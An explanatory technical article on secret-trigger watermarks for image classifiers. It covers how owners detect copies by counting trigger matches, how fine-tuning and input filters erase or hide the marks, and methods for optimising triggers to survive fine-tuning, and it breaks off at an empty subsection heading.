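# Watermark triggers optimised to keep their labels under fine-tuning and to pass as normal images

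## How secret triggers mark an image classifier

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as cat, lorry or stop sign. Building a good one takes a great deal of labelled data, computing time and expertise, while copying a finished one takes almost none of these. Companies that sell access to classifiers either give customers the whole model or keep it on a server and charge per query. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how models get copied under both arrangements. Customers crack the protection on the models they receive, and outsiders train imitations from a server's answers. Whoever has a copy will probably run it as a service. The original owner can then send that service pictures and read the labels it returns, but can't inspect the network behind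 it. Researchers call this black-box access.

Model watermarking lets owners recognise a copy of their model from outside. In the usual black-box method, the owner trains the classifier on a small set of secret images, called triggers, with labels that only the owner knows. The triggers and their labels make up the trigger set. Here, "watermark" means the network's learned behaviour on those images, not a mark on a picture.

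### Scores, loss and boundaries

For each picture a classifier computes one number per class, the score or logit, and returns the class with the highest. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and lorry become probabilities of about 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores, here 3, and it measures how far those scores must shift relative to each other before the label changes.

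The standard measure of error in training is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. In this example, the loss is 0.07 if the picture is labelled a cat and 3.1 if it is labelled a dog. Training changes the network's weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network, usually on different data and with smaller steps.

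Each possible picture is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The decision boundary is the surface where the classifier's top two scores tie, so the label changes when a picture crosses it. This boundary often runs close to ordinary pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has pushed across the boundary by adding a small, carefully computed disturbance, often too faint for a person to notice.

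### Teaching the triggers

Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) give a general algorithm for marking a classifier with secret triggers in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*. The owner picks or makes some images, gives each a label that an ordinary classifier would be unlikely to return, and trains the network on this trigger set together with the normal data. To check a suspicious service later, the owner submits the triggers as if they were ordinary queries and counts how many come back with the secret label. Large networks can memorise a few odd cases without disturbing the rest because they have many more parameters than their task requires.

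*Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2018), one of two papers from 2018 that set the pattern, uses three kinds of trigger. An IBM patent that shares four names with the paper, *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), gives examples of each. The owner can stamp the word "TEST" on photographs of cars and label them "airplane", add a fixed pattern of random noise to the car photographs instead, or give the "airplane" label to pictures unrelated to the task, such as a handwritten "1". The network still recognises cars in unaltered photographs.

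Plain triggers have little effect on a classifier's accuracy. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), Adi, Baum and colleagues used 100 abstract images as triggers and gave each a random label. They put two triggers in every batch of 100 training images (four or eight worked less well), and either trained with them from the start or added them after normal training. With both schedules, the network gave every trigger its assigned label. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the unmarked network classified 93.42 per cent of test images correctly and the marked ones 93.81 and 93.65. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 74.01 per cent to 73.67 and 73.62. According to figures reproduced in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021), the three kinds of trigger used by Zhang and colleagues lowered accuracy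 on CIFAR-10 by between 0.1 and 0.5 of a percentage point.

### Counting matches

Suppose the owner has 50 triggers, the classifier has 10 classes, and 15 of the 50 come back with the secret label. Does that show copying? An independent model, one that somebody else trained without touching the owner's, will match a few by luck. If each trigger matches with probability *r*, the probability of *m* or more matches among *N* triggers is the upper tail of the binomial distribution:

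$$P(\text{at least } m) = \sum_{k=m}^{N} \binom{N}{k} r^k (1-r)^{N-k}$$

With *r* = 1/10, the expected number of chance matches is 5, and the probability of 15 or more is about 7 in 100,000. An owner can also choose a tolerable rate of false accusations and solve for the threshold, as *ActiveMark* (2025) does for a related scheme that hides a string of bits in a model. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the threshold here is 15 matches.

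So the watermark can lose 35 of its 50 labels (70 per cent) and still serve as evidence. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds, and a second column gives the probabilities if chance matches are twice as likely.

| Matches out of 50 | Labels the watermark can lose | Probability by luck, *r* = 1/10 | Probability by luck, *r* = 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 2 in 100 | 56 in 100 |
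| 15 | 35 | 7 in 100,000 | 6 in 100 |
| 20 | 30 | 2 in 100 million | 9 in 10,000 |
| 25 | 25 | 1 in a trillion | 2 in a million |

The match threshold depends on the number of classes and triggers. With 100 classes, six matches out of 50 occur by chance only about once in 100,000 tests. With 10 classes, going from 50 to 100 triggers lowers the share of matches needed to meet the 1 in 10,000 limit from 30 to 24 per cent. An owner who tests a thousand unrelated services at the 15-match threshold has about a 7 per cent chance of wrongly accusing at least one, so anyone searching for copies should want a stricter threshold. The expected number of surviving labels also needs to be above the threshold. If each label survives with probability 30 per cent, the count reaches 15 only slightly more than half the time; at 40 per cent, it does so about 95 per cent of the time.

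Adi and colleagues size the trigger set from the same starting point, using Hoeffding's inequality, a simple upper bound on binomial tails. Worked through, the inequality says that *N* triggers are enough to push the risk of a lucky pass below 2⁻ⁿ if

$$N \ge \frac{n \ln 2}{2\,(s - 1/C)^2}$$

where *s* is the share of matches that the owner requires and *C* the number of classes. Take *n* = 40, which is about one in a trillion. An owner who insists on 90 per cent matches needs 22 triggers by this formula, and one who wants to accept 30 per cent needs 347. The bound is loose (exact calculation asks for fewer), but tolerance for fading does have to come from somewhere, and Adi and colleagues warn that a trigger set can't grow indefinitely without hurting accuracy.

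All of this depends on the figure for *r*, and 1/*C* is safe only if the owner draws every label uniformly at random, independently of the image. An independent model then matches each trigger with probability 1/*C*, whatever label it returns. Adi and colleagues drew labels this way, and their unmarked networks matched 7 per cent of triggers on CIFAR-10, 1 per cent on CIFAR-100 and none on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. *Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks* (Li and Wang, 2022) also tests against 1/*C*, with labels from a pseudorandom function.

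In the patent's scheme, by contrast, every trigger typically carries the same label. An independent classifier might put all noisy pictures in one class, and if that class happens to be "airplane", all 50 match at once. The matches are then not independent, so the binomial formula doesn't apply. Gu and colleagues assume that unmarked models will classify such queries randomly, and reckon that a single query can be enough to detect a copy, which seems far too generous. *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking* (2019) raises a related worry, that a very prominent trigger pattern may produce the secret label in unmarked networks. The sensible remedy is to estimate how often the suspect model returns each class on random inputs and derive the threshold from those frequencies, as Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025) do in *ChainMarks*. The caution applies even more to any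 trigger whose pixels the owner has tuned towards its label, since the image and label are then no longer chosen independently.

The count is also not evidence of ownership if the claimant chose the triggers after seeing the suspect model. Anyone can easily make adversarial examples, which are images designed to get chosen labels from a given network, and use them as triggers to falsely claim that network. Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment beforehand, which hides the triggers and labels but prevents the owner from changing them later.

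### Training the mark away, or turning the queries away

A copyist who suspects a watermark can target the network or the queries used to check for it. Of the attacks named in *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), removal and overwriting roughly fit the first approach, and detection and invalidation the second.

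Attacks on the network mostly involve fine-tuning it on ordinary pictures, without triggers, until the secret labels fade. Adi and colleagues found their watermark hard to remove this way. When they trained with triggers from the start, recall stayed near 100 per cent after as much fine-tuning as the original training. Even after they retrained the CIFAR-10 network for a different set of photographs, it kept 72 per cent of its trigger labels, well above any threshold in the table. However, they measured that 72 per cent after restoring the network's original output layer, which an owner with only black-box access can't do.

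Lee and colleagues got much worse results in a wider test. They put 11 schemes on five datasets, 55 marked models in all, and fine-tuned each for ten passes over half of the test set plus some extra images that the marked model had labelled itself. If a watermark counts as surviving when the model still gives 10 per cent of the trigger labels, fine-tuning removed 19 of the 55. If the threshold is 80 per cent, it removed 36. Neither threshold suits a ten-class problem, because an independent model passes the first more often than not, and the second rejects watermarks that would still be overwhelming evidence.

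Lee and colleagues also simulated adversarial tuning, in which an attacker who knows the method forges images resembling the owner's triggers and trains the network to give them other labels. On CIFAR-10, recall of noise triggers was 99 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning but 4 per cent after adversarial tuning.

A copyist can also attack the queries without changing the network. They put a filter in front of it that either detects unusual inputs and answers them with a random label, or smooths or compresses every picture in the hope of spoiling the pattern the trigger depends on. The watermark is still in the network, but the owner can't read it. Lee and colleagues examined 11 schemes and found all of them vulnerable to this kind of detection. The drawback for the copyist is that the filter also refuses or garbles some honest customers' pictures.

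The two attacks are more effective together. If fine-tuning leaves 60 per cent of 50 trigger labels intact, 30 still match, which is a comfortable pass. If a filter instead catches 60 per cent of the triggers and answers them at random, about 23 match, which is still a pass. With both attacks, the expected count drops to 15, right at the pass threshold. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a survey, tested 11 schemes, some of a different type, against a large set of attacks. No single attack removed every watermark, but combined attacks did.

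Making triggers harder to remove by fine-tuning can make them easier to filter out. Choi and colleagues use pseudorandom noise images as triggers because they are so unlike natural pictures that training on natural pictures should do little to change the labels the model gives them. The results of Lee and colleagues partly support this idea. Unrelated pictures, such as a handwritten "1", kept over 92 per cent of their labels through ordinary fine-tuning on all five datasets, whereas stamped training images kept between 0 and 57 per cent. Noise was less reliable, keeping over 80 per cent on three datasets but under 6 per cent on the other two. However, pictures unlike the normal inputs are also the easiest for a filter to pick out. For example, a service that identifies food has no reason to receive handwritten digits.

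A trigger that looks like an ordinary customer's photograph should get past the filter, but it also resembles the images the copyist uses for fine-tuning, and training on those images pulls its label back towards the ordinary one. To avoid this trade-off, Li and Wang propose post-triggers, images that an optimiser adjusts until their labels survive a simulated round of fine-tuning. They argue that the same adjustment leaves a network unable to tell the triggers from normal pictures.

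## Why further training changes a trigger's label

When a copyist fine-tunes a network on ordinary pictures, the network gradually loses its trigger labels even though it never trains on a trigger. The network uses the same weights for every picture, so changing them to improve its answer on one picture also shifts its scores on others. The approximate size of this shift can be calculated with a little calculus.

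### One step of fine-tuning

Let $z_c(t)$ be the score of class *c* on trigger *t*. Its gradient, $\nabla z_c(t)$, has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the score changes as that weight increases. If training changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta w$, the score changes by about $\nabla z_c(t) \cdot \Delta w$, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.

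In each step of gradient descent, the copyist moves the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss on some normal pictures. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. With the cross-entropy loss, each picture *x* contributes the gradient of every class score $z_k(x)$, multiplied by an error. The error is the target $y_k(x)$, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, minus the network's probability $p_k(x)$. Substituting this step for $\Delta w$ gives

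$$\Delta z_c(t) \approx \eta \sum_x \sum_k \underbrace{\big(y_k(x) - p_k(x)\big)}_{\text{error}}\;\underbrace{\nabla z_c(t)\cdot\nabla z_k(x)}_{\text{overlap}}$$

So a normal picture moves a trigger's score only if the network still makes some error on the picture and the two gradients overlap. The errors vary a lot. For example, the earlier picture had scores of 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and lorry. If it is correctly labelled as a cat in the copyist's data, the error on the cat score is 0.064, but if it is labelled as a dog, the error is −0.936, about fifteen times as large in size.

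*Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (Ren, Guo and Sutherland, 2022) derives the same relation for probabilities instead of scores, in a study of how networks learn from wrongly labelled training images. In each pass over the data, such an image produces one update towards its own label. Similar images have a large overlap with it, so their updates pull its prediction towards their labels, while dissimilar images barely move it. A trigger is, to the network, a wrongly labelled image. While the owner is marking the network, the trigger's own updates hold its label in place. Fine-tuning no longer includes those updates, so only the pull from other images remains.

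Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learning when a network is trained on one task after another. Doan, Bennani and colleagues analyse it for very wide networks in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020). The gradients of these networks stay almost constant, so the one-step estimate holds throughout training. Forgetting grows with the overlap between the old and new tasks, and is zero if the network already fits the new task perfectly.

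Their measure squares the change in each prediction, so it doesn't distinguish a weakened label from a strengthened one, and that difference matters for a watermark. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) uses "transfer" for loss gradients that point the same way, so that learning one example helps the other, and "interference" for gradients that oppose each other. If the gradients are at right angles, the first-order change in the other example's loss is zero. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) explains that the remaining change shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

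### A two-dimensional example

A classifier with two inputs and two weights can illustrate all of this. Its score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and it outputs "plus" if the score is positive and "minus" if it is negative. The gradient of the score with respect to the weights is the input $(x_1, x_2)$, so the overlap between two inputs is their dot product.

Suppose normal data always have a second coordinate of zero, and the plus class has positive first coordinates. The watermarked classifier has weights (1, 2), and its owner has trained it to answer "plus" on three triggers. Fine-tuning on normal data can therefore change only the first weight. It raises that weight, say to 3, because a larger value makes the classifier more confident on both classes.

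| Trigger, with the label "plus" | Score at weights (1, 2) | Score at (3, 2) | Score at (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated: (0, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Opposed: (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Agreeing: (0.6, 0.8) | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

The isolated trigger has no overlap with any normal input, so its score stays at 2. The opposed trigger lies on the minus side of the axis that the normal data use. Its overlap with a normal plus example at (1, 0) is −0.6, so every training step that raises that example's score lowers the trigger's, and its label flips. The opposed trigger loses 1.2 in total, and the agreeing trigger gains the same amount because fine-tuning on the normal task also reinforces its label.

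The last column adds weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Training on the normal data keeps restoring the first weight but not the second. Once the second weight has decayed to 0, the isolated trigger scores 0 and has no label, so only the agreeing trigger keeps its label.

A trigger's label can therefore last because normal data don't affect it (isolation) or because they support it (agreement). Isolation is less secure. The copyist can also deliberately set the second weight to zero without losing any accuracy on normal data. With agreement, the label lasts as long as the classifier can still do the normal task, and a bound in *BadCLIP++* (2026), a study of labels planted by attackers, suggests the same for larger networks when the learning rate is small. But agreement is poor evidence of copying, because the same classifier trained only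 on normal data also ends up with a positive first weight and a second weight near 0, and so also answers "plus" on the agreeing trigger.

In simple cases, enough fine-tuning on clean data eventually erases the watermark. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves this for strongly convex losses, which have a single lowest point. The loss in the example is strongly convex once weight decay is included. (A backdoor is a planted response to chosen inputs, the same mechanism as a trigger set but usually the work of an attacker.) Fine-tuning brings the weights arbitrarily close to those of a model trained only on clean data, and at that point nothing distinguishes a copy from an independent model.

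Further training can take many steps to change a trigger's label, though. With a learning rate of 0.05 and a typical decay coefficient of 0.0005, plain gradient descent shrinks an unused weight by one part in 40,000 per step, so halving it takes about 28,000 steps. Momentum, a common setting that carries part of each step over into the next, can cut this to about 2,800. Large networks also have many low points in their loss. The experiments in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) suggest that fine-tuning on clean data often stays in the region where planted labels survive, and that pushing the weights away from their starting point removes the labels without harming normal performance. An owner therefore relies on the copyist stopping early, or at least keeping the weights close to where they started.

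### The learning rate

How far the weights move depends heavily on the learning rate, which multiplies everything in the first-order formula. In the example, the opposed trigger's label flips once the first weight passes 2.67. If the normal examples are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), this takes about 270 steps at a learning rate of 0.05 and about 13,300 at 0.001. A copyist who stopped after 270 steps at the lower rate would see no change in the label and wrongly conclude that the watermark resists fine-tuning.

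The early tests seem to have used learning rates too low to change the trigger labels. Adi and colleagues fine-tuned at 0.001, a hundredth of the starting rate of the original training. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *REFIT*, a method for removing watermarks by fine-tuning, repeated the marking procedure and then fine-tuned with a rate that started at 0.00001 and doubled every 20 passes over the data. The trigger labels hardly changed at around 0.001, changed noticeably near 0.005, and were lost only at higher rates.

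Each time the learning rate doubled, accuracy on normal pictures dropped and then recovered over the next 20 passes, while the network kept losing the trigger labels. The formula accounts for this because a big step increases the network's errors on normal pictures, and larger errors mean larger pushes on the triggers. Normal accuracy recovers because the copyist's data contain normal pictures but no triggers. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) gives a bound on the forgetting in one step. Its leading term grows with the learning rate times the square root of the fine-tuning loss, so a fiftyfold rate and a fourfold loss together raise that term a hundredfold.

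Chen and colleagues therefore start fine-tuning at a learning rate of about 0.05 and lower it gradually. With 80 per cent of the CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 training set, this removed the watermarks and left test accuracy higher than that of the marked model. The settings from earlier work left more than 95 per cent of the trigger labels in place. Removing the watermarks with only 20 per cent of the training set lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 5 on CIFAR-100. Adding unlabelled pictures from elsewhere and labelling them with the marked model brought accuracy back to the original level with only 20 to 30 per cent of the training set, a realistic amount for somebody who has a reason to steal a model.

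*Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the same dependence on learning rate in other schemes. One of them, ROSE, kept 77.5 per cent of its trigger labels after fine-tuning at a rate of 0.001, 42.5 per cent at 0.01 and 10 per cent at 0.02, so a claim that a watermark survives fine-tuning means little without the learning rate.

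*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), on watermarks for robot-control networks, gives a theoretical argument that a trigger can keep its label under moderate fine-tuning. The weights can move no further than the sum of the learning rates times the largest gradient, so a label with a big enough margin survives. But the copyist chooses the learning rates, and raising them raises this limit.

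### Which triggers fade

In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) compared kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and ViT-S, a small vision transformer. Each watermark had 200 triggers of one kind: training photographs with added noise, photographs with text on top, adversarial examples, or unrelated pictures of house numbers. The triggers either all had the label "airplane" or had various labels. Nearly every network learned nearly all its triggers under the five marking methods tested, which included the plain method of Adi and colleagues and that of Gan and colleagues.

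Ngo and colleagues then fine-tuned each network for 50 passes over the held-out 30 per cent of the training photographs, about 2,900 steps, at learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001. They used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step and generally works at lower rates, so these rates are not directly comparable with 0.05. The largest equals the starting rate of the original training, which makes it a severe test by the standards of this literature.

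Trigger recall fell for all five methods, and none was consistently the best. Recall on noise triggers fluctuated even at the lowest rate. Triggers that shared one label mostly lasted better than those with various labels, most clearly on the transformer. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a single label takes up less of the network's capacity. However, when all the triggers share a label, their matches are no longer independent evidence.

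More surprisingly, training the faded networks further on the original training data, without any triggers, restored some of the lost labels. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0001, another 30 passes restored labels for noise, adversarial and unrelated triggers on both networks, and recall of noise triggers returned to as much as 100 per cent. On ResNet-18, unrelated triggers recovered after fine-tuning at all three rates, though their recall varied widely after the higher two. Text triggers recovered poorly, and some lost further labels.

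The two-weight example can't reproduce this recovery, because nothing in it lowers the first weight again. Ngo and colleagues explain the recovery by the shape of the loss. The owner's training brings the weights to a point where the loss is low on both the normal data and the triggers. If fine-tuning leaves the weights in the basin around that point, training on the original data again brings them back to roughly the same place. In most of their plots, the weights' path turns sharply towards lower trigger loss once training on the original data resumes. Text triggers look like ordinary photographs apart from the lettering, so on this account both the fine-tuning and the retraining interfere with them.

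Restoration has limited practical use because the owner would need to train the suspect's network. Ngo and colleagues therefore imagine a service that lets customers fine-tune its model, or a neutral party who does the retraining. Restoration also failed on extracted models, which a copyist trains from scratch on the original model's outputs. Mixing original data into the fine-tuning, one batch for every two of the new data, slowed the watermark's fading on ResNet-18 for noise and unrelated triggers but didn't help the transformer.

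The results for unrelated pictures and those of Lee and colleagues fit the idea of isolation, but the measurements of Gan and colleagues fit it much less well. Gan and colleagues marked ResNet-18 networks with three kinds of one-label triggers and fine-tuned them for 30 passes, starting at a learning rate of 0.05. The table gives the percentage of trigger labels kept after fine-tuning, first with plain marking and then with their own method.

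| Data | Trigger | Plain marking | Gan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Text | 57 | 97 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 28 | 67 |
| CIFAR-10 | Unrelated | 19 | 96 |
| CIFAR-100 | Text | 20 | 97 |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 61 | 85 |
| CIFAR-100 | Unrelated | 7 | 97 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Text | 22 | 58 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Noise | 10 | 34 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Unrelated | 47 | 94 |

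With plain marking, unrelated pictures did worst on both CIFAR datasets and best on the ImageNet subset. The high learning rate is probably part of the reason, since the first-order account describes small steps. Another reason is that overlap depends on gradients, and a picture's appearance is only a rough guide to it. A house number and a photograph of a lorry pass through the same early layers, which respond to edges and colours found in both, so a trigger can look nothing like the training images and still depend on weights that fine-tuning changes.

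### Hardening the weights

Gan and colleagues also measured how far a marked network is from one without the watermark. On CIFAR-10, 40 fine-tuning steps at a learning rate of 0.05 moved the weights by 14 per cent of their length (the square root of the sum of their squares). Most of the trigger labels disappeared, while normal accuracy stayed high. When they instead moved the weights in the direction that raises the trigger loss fastest, a shift of only 3 per cent brought trigger recall close to zero, also with high normal accuracy. A copyist can't compute that direction without the triggers or good forgeries of them. But there are so many unmarked networks near the marked one that ordinary fine-tuning is likely to reach one.

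Their remedy is to train against the worst of these neighbours. In place of the usual trigger loss, the owner minimises

$$L(w;\ \text{normal data}) + \alpha \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon \|w\|} L(w + \delta;\ \text{triggers})$$

The inner part searches for the small weight change δ that most damages the trigger labels, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that the labels survive that change. Finding the exact worst case would be too slow, so the owner approximates it with a single step. In each round, they compute the gradient of the trigger loss, move the weights by 2 per cent of their norm in the direction that increases the loss, and compute the trigger gradient again. They then return to the original weights and update them using this second gradient and the gradient from normal data.

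At first, hardening the watermark didn't help. On CIFAR-10 with text triggers, six removal attacks lowered recall by an average of 59 points for the plain watermark and 63 for the hardened one. Gan and colleagues traced the problem to batch normalisation, in which a layer rescales its inputs by the mean and variance of the current batch. The owner was hardening the network on batches of triggers, whose statistics differ from those of the clean pictures that an attacker uses. When they took the statistics from clean pictures instead, the average drop in recall shrank to 10 points.

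The improvement in the table is large, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by less than half a point. On the ImageNet subset it falls by 1 to 3 points, and the noise triggers still lose two thirds of their labels. The guarantee is also narrower than an owner would want, because the training covers weight changes only up to a fixed size, while a copyist can change the weights as much as they like as long as normal accuracy holds up. Gan and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their setting as a first requirement.

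*Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2023) combines a similar weight perturbation with unusual triggers, for owners who no longer have the training data. ("OoD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training images.) The owner makes many small patches from one large photograph, of a busy city street in the main experiments, by cropping, rotating and recolouring it. Most patches keep the label the classifier already gives them, which roughly preserves its normal behaviour. The remaining tenth get a small pattern and a secret label. During part of the marking, the owner shifts each layer's weights in a harmful direction, by up to 10 per cent of the length of its weight vector on CIFAR-10, and trains the network to keep its labels despite the shift.

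Ordinary fine-tuning of all layers on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data left about 97 per cent of the trigger labels in place. After a harsher attack, which resets the last layer to random values before fine-tuning, the two trigger patterns kept 57.5 and 24.2 per cent of their labels with the weight perturbation, and 19.9 and 12.8 per cent without it. An unmarked network after the same treatment gives the secret label on about 7 and 6 per cent of the triggers, so the weaker pattern gives an owner modest evidence that a network is theirs. Adding the watermark also lowered accuracy from 94.0 per cent to 91.0 and 91.8 per cent for the two patterns.

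Yu and colleagues also marked networks in the traditional way, with patterns on ordinary training photographs. Those triggers kept only about 4 and 3 per cent of their labels under the harsher attack, and the researchers conclude that triggers unlike the training data are much harder to remove. That is probably right, but the gap between 4 and 57.5 per cent overstates the difference, because a good part of the 57.5 comes from the weight perturbation. It is fairer to compare 4 and 3 per cent with the 19.9 and 12.8 per cent that the patches kept without the perturbation, and the patches still did better.

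Both hardening methods start from triggers the owner has already chosen and optimise only the network's weights, so that the triggers keep their labels over a wider region. But the overlap in the first-order formula depends on the trigger as well as the weights. Changing a trigger's pixels changes its gradient, and therefore how training on each normal picture affects the trigger's label.

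## Optimising a trigger against simulated fine-tuning

Li and Wang designed their method for someone who has a trained classifier but not its training photographs. For example, a company may want to watermark a network it has bought, and the seller usually has good reasons not to share the photographs. The method needs only a secret key and the clean network, meaning the network before marking. The owner uses the key to create labelled triggers and trains a generator to make substitutes for the photographs. They then adjust each trigger until its label survives fine-tuning on the substitutes, and train the network to give the adjusted triggers their labels.

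### From a key to a chain of triggers

The key can be any digital information. A hash function turns an input into a string of bits that looks random, and it is one-way if nobody can practically work back from the output to the input. Li and Wang apply one such function, *h*, to the key to get the last two codes in a sequence of *N*. A second function, *g*, then combines each neighbouring pair of codes into the code before them:

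$$(u_{N-1}, u_N) = h(\text{key}), \qquad u_n = g(u_{n+1}, u_{n+2})$$

Two public functions turn each code into a trigger. The encoder *T* makes the image, and the pseudorandom function *c* picks its label. Li and Wang try four encoders: random noise, a random image-generating network, the generator that also makes the stand-in images, and Wonder Filter, which uses pixel values far outside the normal range.

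Suppose there are five codes. To prove ownership, the owner gives codes 1, 2 and 3 to an arbiter, such as a court, along with their images and labels. The arbiter computes $g(u_2, u_3)$, confirms that it equals $u_1$, and sends the images to the suspect service. To get the fourth code, an eavesdropper who knows these three has to find an input *x* for which $g(u_3, x) = u_2$, and if *g* is one-way they can only guess. The codes must be long enough that nobody can try every possibility. Anyone with codes 4 and 5 can compute the other three, so the owner releases the low-numbered codes first and never shows the key.

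For each new proof, Li and Wang have the owner move the window of *K* released codes forward by one. This defeats an eavesdropper who presents the overheard codes as their own, because the owner can produce one more, and Li and Wang calculate that this works for at least *N* − *K* rounds. But an eavesdropper who blocks the images they have seen leaves only one working trigger in the next window, so the owner has to move forward by *K* codes each time. With 10 triggers per proof, 50 triggers then allow five proofs. With ten classes, seven of the 10 triggers must match to keep the probability of passing by chance below 1 in 10,000, so the watermark can lose only three labels out of ten.

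The chain also prevents someone from falsely claiming a network with ready-made adversarial examples, because the code fixes both the image and the label. The claimant can still try many keys, though. With ten classes and a threshold of 15 matches out of 50, about one key in 14,000 passes by luck, so the arbiter should either accept only keys that the claimant registered before the suspect network existed or require many more matches.

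### Stand-in images

Simulating fine-tuning takes normal pictures. To make substitutes, Li and Wang use a form of distillation, which means training a second network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a first, the teacher. In the version that Fang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation*, describe, a generator network *G* turns random numbers *z* into images, and the measure of disagreement between teacher and student is the average absolute gap between their *n* outputs on those images:

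$$D = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\frac{1}{n}\,\big\|\text{teacher}(G(z)) - \text{student}(G(z))\big\|_1\right]$$

Training alternates between five student steps that lower *D* and one generator step that raises it by changing the images to ones on which the two networks still disagree. Fang and colleagues use the absolute gap because the gradients of the usual squared error shrink as the student catches up, and the generator then stops learning.

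The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 student that learned from a larger ResNet-34 teacher on different images. The teacher scores 95.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 77.5 per cent on CIFAR-100.

| Images the student learned from | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training photographs | 93.9 | 73.3 |
| Similar photographs from another collection | 91.2 | 69.0 |
| Generated images | 93.3 | 67.7 |
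| Unrelated street scenes | 44.5 | 13.3 |
| Random noise | 10.1 | 1.5 |

So distillation with generated images transfers nearly everything a ten-class network has learned, but rather less of what a hundred-class network has. Yet Fang and colleagues report that people can't recognise anything in these images. This matters for simulating fine-tuning, because the distillation results don't measure how much the images' gradients overlap with a trigger's. Training on a generated image that works well for distillation can still affect the network's response to a particular trigger differently from training on a real photograph.

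Distillation is also slow. Yan, Li and Wang (2024), in *Data-Free Watermark for Deep Neural Networks by Truncated Adversarial Distillation*, stop it once the loss curve has finished its steep early fall, which they take to be when its second-order difference drops to a tenth of its early maximum. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this cut the time from 3 hours 39 minutes to 51 minutes and changed the marked network's accuracy from 95.26 to 95.23 per cent. They argue that the marked network starts from the clean network's weights, so the easy images from early in distillation are enough to keep it close to them. They tested this only for preserving accuracy, and an owner who also wants to simulate a copyist's fine-tuning may still need the harder images.

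### The loop

The owner starts with the image $T(u)$ that the code produces and repeats three steps. Li and Wang run 30 rounds for each trigger.

1. Teach the clean network the current trigger with its secret label.
2. Generate 100 stand-in images, label them with the clean network's own answers, and fine-tune the network from step 1 on them. The result is $\hat{M}$, a simulation of what the copyist would have.
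3. Hold $\hat{M}$ fixed and change the trigger's pixels to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = \text{CE}\big(c(u), \hat{M}(P)\big) + \lambda_1 \|P - T(u)\|_2^2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss for the secret label on the fine-tuned network, so it is small when the network still predicts that label. The second is the squared distance between the adjusted image *P* and the original trigger, summed over all pixel values. The constant λ₁ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The final *P* is the post-trigger.

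The labels in step 2 make the simulation fairly mild. The taught network differs from the clean one only by what it learned from the trigger, so training it on the clean network's outputs mostly moves it back towards the clean network. A copyist with real labelled photographs and a high learning rate can change it much more. Li and Wang also want post-triggers to resist adversarial tuning, but no step of the loop simulates it.

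As written, the algorithm also handles each trigger separately, but in Li and Wang's description of the loss, the network learns the current post-triggers together. The difference could matter because the final network has to keep all 50 labels at once, and teaching it one trigger shifts its scores for the others.

An ordinary adversarial example comes from a very similar formula. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, write it as a search for the disturbance *r* that minimises

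$$L(F(x+r),\, y') + \alpha\|r\|$$

where *F* is the network under attack and *y′* is the wrong label. The network *F* never changes during this search. In Li and Wang's loss, the network $\hat{M}$ has just learned the trigger and then partly forgotten it, so it depends on the trigger. A change to the pixels changes what the network learns in step 1, which changes what is left after step 2, and that changes which pixels are best in step 3. Solving for everything at once would mean differentiating through the whole course of teaching and fine-tuning. Li and Wang avoid this by updating the network and the trigger in turn.

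### The two-weight example, continued

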